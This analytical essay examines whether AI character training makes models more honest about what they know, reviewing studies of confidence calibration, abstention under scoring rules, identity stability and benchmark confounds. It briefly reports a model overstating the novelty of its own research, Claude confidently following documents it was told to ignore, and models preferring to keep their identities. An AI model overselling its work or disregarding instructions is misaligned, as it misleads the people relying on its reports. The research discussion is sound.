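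Anthropic released the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), testers describe them as clearer communicators than earlier versions. But *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card on an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 for difficult scientific work. The model overrated the novelty of its minor variations on existing research, and the card calls it "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". A model can be careful about dates and birthplaces and still oversell its own ideas, and no benchmark here would detect that because there is no answer key for novelty.

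No developer seems to have published results for a released model with and without its character training. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports scores for both character traits and factual honesty, but all of them are for the finished model, so they cannot show how much of the model's performance on AA-Omniscience comes from its character.

### Confidence in famous names

Independent researchers have compared developers' models to see whether their confidence depends on what they know or on how famous the subject is. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name could suppress the tendency to decline to answer, even when the model lacked the fact. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tests for the same weakness in models' ratings of their own confidence.

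The test used 200 factual questions, half about subjects with very many Wikipedia page views and half about subjects with very few. A model typically saw its own earlier answer, then a document that contradicted it with a plausible falsehood. It reasoned step by step, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and gave a final answer. Jeripity Venkata compared the ratings with the page views and with whether the model knew the fact before seeing the document. The last two columns cover only the obscure subjects and show how often the final answer matched neither the truth nor the document, usually because the model hedged, and how often the model accepted the false claim with a confidence of 1 or 2.

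| Model | Correlation of confidence with fame | Correlation of confidence with knowledge | Neither answer | Accepted with low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.384 | 0.387 | 46% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.291 | 0.283 | 40% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.316 | 0.245 | 22% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 0.312 | 0.211 | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.234 | 0.132 | 51% | 1% |

Claude's confidence correlated as strongly with its knowledge as with the subject's fame, while GPT-4o's correlated more strongly with fame. This would fit the view that Claude has a more accurate picture of its own abilities. But the two correlations are of different kinds, one for a ranking and one for a yes-or-no fact, so small gaps between them mean little. DeepSeek V3 also showed almost no gap. Models also know more about famous subjects, so a model's confidence would correlate with fame even if it depended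 only on knowledge.

Among obscure subjects, fame didn't predict confidence, and knowledge predicted it only weakly. The correlation between knowledge and confidence across models was 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in confidence, so the ratings reflected little, if any, self-knowledge.

In six of the eight model variants, lower confidence went with accepting the document, as it should, with correlations between −0.156 and −0.230. In both Claude variants, the correlation was close to zero, which also seems to count against Claude. Jeripity Venkata concludes that Claude's varied ratings are a "performance of calibration without calibration" and that Claude confidently follows documents it has been told to ignore.

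That conclusion is probably too harsh. The overall figures include a condition in which models had to answer only from the document, so accepting it was correct and confidence meant confidence in the document. Without that condition, and for obscure subjects only, the correlation was −0.587 for Claude and −0.726 for GPT-4o, so Claude's ratings were strongly related to its decisions, though somewhat less than GPT-4o's. This smaller set also includes the prompts that told models to rely on their own knowledge, where Claude's confidence was supposed to have gone wrong. Claude ran at a higher temperature than most of the other models, but raising GPT-4o's temperature to match barely changed its correlation (−0.735).

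Newer models rate their confidence on ordinary questions much better than older ones did. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 100 trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash and had them state their confidence in each answer. Claude had an AUROC of 0.937 and an expected calibration error of 0.048, and DeepSeek had 0.956 and 0.029. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues had found AUROC values close to chance for ChatGPT. Anthropic trains Claude on a long account of its character, but DeepSeek's model did at least as well, so that kind of training can't be necessary for good confidence ratings on trivia.

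The test is too small to rank Claude and DeepSeek. After Meyer and colleagues corrected the marking and dropped a disputed question, Claude had only eight errors and DeepSeek nine. Before the correction, seven right answers were marked wrong, such as "Hazell" where the answer key had "James Hazell", and each would have looked like overconfidence.

DeepSeek's measured confidence also depended on how the researchers asked for it. When they fixed its answers and asked in a separate message how likely each was to be true, its average confidence was 78%, although 91% of the answers were right. DeepSeek was therefore underconfident by this method, but well calibrated by the other. Rewording the separate question, or asking for the chance of being wrong instead, moved the confidence for between 4% and 9% of the answers across an 80% cut-off. A reader who saw only one of these results might mistake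 it for a fixed trait of the model.

### Following a stated scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a confidence threshold in each question and tried this on four frontier models. Moon reports that the models declined more questions as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

Moon then tested the proposal on the 12 copies of small open models, three from each family. A compliant model should answer fewer questions as the threshold rises, and should never decline a question at a low threshold that it answers at a higher one. When the threshold went from 50% to 90%, the average abstention rate fell by 5.5 percentage points instead of rising. Depending on the model, no fixed set of beliefs could justify the decisions on between 1% and 40% of questions.

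The prompt's wording had a far larger effect than the threshold. The table shows average abstention on the same 500 questions, with the threshold at 75% when the prompt stated one.

| Prompt | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| The rule in Kalai and colleagues' words | 20% |
| The rule as a penalty in points | 24% |
| Two paraphrases of the rule | 35% and 10% |
| The rule, with a request for a short reply | 9% |
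| Permission to abstain, without a threshold | 55% |
| The rule, with "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

With the last prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one point. Apparently, the models responded to being offered a phrase, and the threshold for using it made little difference.

Such wording can reverse which developer's model appears more cautious. At the 75% threshold, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model declined 32% of the questions and the Allen Institute's Tulu 3 declined 4%. After Moon added the "I abstain" line, Mistral's model declined 49% and Tulu 3 declined 76%.

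The models' P(True) ratings contained information that their decisions to abstain didn't use. Moon made the models answer every question, rescaled the ratings with the help of known answers, and accepted an answer only if its rescaled rating exceeded the threshold. With a 50% threshold, this procedure accepted 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. When the models decided for themselves under the "I abstain" prompt, they answered only 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. With 1 point for a right answer and 0.5 for an abstention, Moon's procedure scored 0.092 points per question more than abstaining every time, and the models' own decisions scored 0.025 more. Giving only the right answers and abstaining on the rest would have scored 0.237 more.

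The outside rule can also fail badly when its correction is learned on familiar questions and applied to unfamiliar ones. When Moon fitted the rescaling on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another that included many obscure subjects, the rescaling did worse at the 75% threshold than declining to answer every question.

Small models may also be unable to apply a threshold at all. Moon showed them their own answers, told them the probability that each was right, and asked whether to give that answer. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. The frontier models' partial response to the threshold suggests that this kind of failure depends a good deal on ability, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to a lack of modesty.

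### Do models with steadier identities abstain better?

If a stable identity helped, models that hold on to a description of themselves should be better at judging what they know. In 2026, researchers gave fifteen models from six companies a description of what they were and asked them to rate possible replacements from −2 to +2. The models gave positive ratings to coherent descriptions, such as those identifying the model with its weights (+0.59) or its character (+0.58). They gave negative ratings to bare lists of rules (−0.96) and rated a description that contradicted itself even lower (−1.72).

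In a second experiment with thirteen of the models, each of six coherent identities was stable. Models that held one chose to keep it between 75% and 96% of the time, whereas models told only that they were an AI assistant chose to switch in 84% of trials. When given only that description, eleven of the thirteen preferred to identify with their character. Newer models had firmer preferences than older ones.

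These results don't yet show whether self-concept affects honesty about the limits of knowledge, because the experiments included no factual questions. Comparing the preferences with published abstention scores wouldn't help much either. With thirteen models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, and these models aren't independent, because several come from the same company. Release date is an even bigger problem. Newer models have firmer preferences about their identity and know more facts, so firm preferences and factual knowledge would probably be correlated even if neither affected the other.

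Steadiness also needs a better definition before anyone tests it. Nearly every model kept nearly every coherent identity, so that measure shows little difference between models. The models differed more in how sure they wanted to be about their own nature. Grok 4 preferred a settled view of itself, while several Claude models preferred deep uncertainty. Anthropic encourages Claude to be uncertain about itself, and that habit may not carry over to questions of fact. In interviews, Mythos 5.1 often remarks that its reports about itself may only reflect its training, yet it declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 did.

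A more informative experiment would test one model at a time. The researchers could give it each of the descriptions they have already written, which are matched for length and style and include the contradictory one, and ask the same few thousand factual questions each time. If a coherent identity improves discrimination, the AUROC should be lowest with the contradictory description. Size, training data and release date would not affect the comparison, because the weights stay the same.

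### Why comparisons between released models can't isolate identity

Model size affects nearly every score. Larger models contain more knowledge, so they answer more questions correctly, and this changes which questions are left for them to get wrong or decline. Comparing models of similar accuracy only partly corrects for this, because two models can each get 57% right on quite different questions, and one model's remaining questions may be much easier to recognise as doubtful.

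If a test's questions appeared in a model's training text, the model will answer them correctly and confidently whether or not it can judge the limits of its knowledge. Moon checked for this and found that 86 of 1,000 questions overlapped with the open models' published post-training data. Leaving them out didn't change the main conclusions. Nobody outside a company can run this check on a closed model.

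The effect of reasoning is less clear. AbstentionBench found that it made abstention worse. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, switching Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning on or off hardly changed how well its confidence matched its knowledge. The second comparison is cleaner because only the reasoning setting changed, but it covers only one model and uses a rather coarse scale.

Rewards for abstention are probably the hardest factor to separate from character, because developers tend to introduce both together. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated as part of its character. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes both net scores that penalise guessing and a definition of honesty that rules out giving vague, heavily hedged answers to avoid controversy. Companies now also have a commercial reason to train models to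 abstain. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists AA-Omniscience among the ten tests in its general intelligence index, so needless guessing can lower a model's place in a prominent ranking. If a company with a strong interest in character also trains harder on such tests, its models will look as if their character made them honest.

Prompts differ between tests, and between a test and the product. Anthropic found that the instructions it adds on its website improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, and such instructions could also affect abstention. Some products pass a conversation to another model. For example, when a safeguard stops Fable 5.1 from answering a question about biology, Opus 5 may answer instead. A benchmark score for the product can therefore reflect the behavior of two models.

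A model's character can also affect how its replies are graded. Moon's tests used two methods to count abstentions. In the first, a grader judged whether the reply gave a real answer. In the second, a reply counted as an abstention only if the model explicitly declined to answer in its first sentence. For one reasoning model, the first method found abstentions in 20% of replies and the second in 1%. By the second method, a character that declines in a roundabout, friendly way would seem much less honest than one that declines bluntly, even if both declined the same questions.

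### What a developer could publish

A developer could remove most of these problems by training variants of one model. All would start from the same pretrained network and receive the same factual data, reasoning training and rewards for abstention. One would also get the full character training, and another would get an equal amount of text that describes no character. A third would get the character training without the passages about calibration and admitting mistakes, so any gain it showed could not be due to an explicit request for calibration.

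Developers already test variants of their models for safety. Anthropic tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards, and gives outside evaluators versions with and without harmlessness training. A variant without character training would add expense, but a company could start with a smaller model. The company would also need to train each variant several times, because Feng and colleagues' results varied so much with the random seed.

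A developer would need to release results for each question rather than averages such as a net score or a hallucination rate. These should show the outcome first with an answer required and then with the option to decline, along with the model's stated confidence and its reply to "Are you sure?". To keep the questions out of future training data, the developer could withhold their text and publish only their subject and difficulty. It should also repeat the test with several wordings and no system prompt, and have people check a sample of the marking without knowing which variant of the model wrote each reply.

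Even without new training, a company could state how its reward system scored "I don't know" compared with a wrong answer. If two companies scored these very differently, we should expect their models to abstain at different rates, whatever the models' characters are like.
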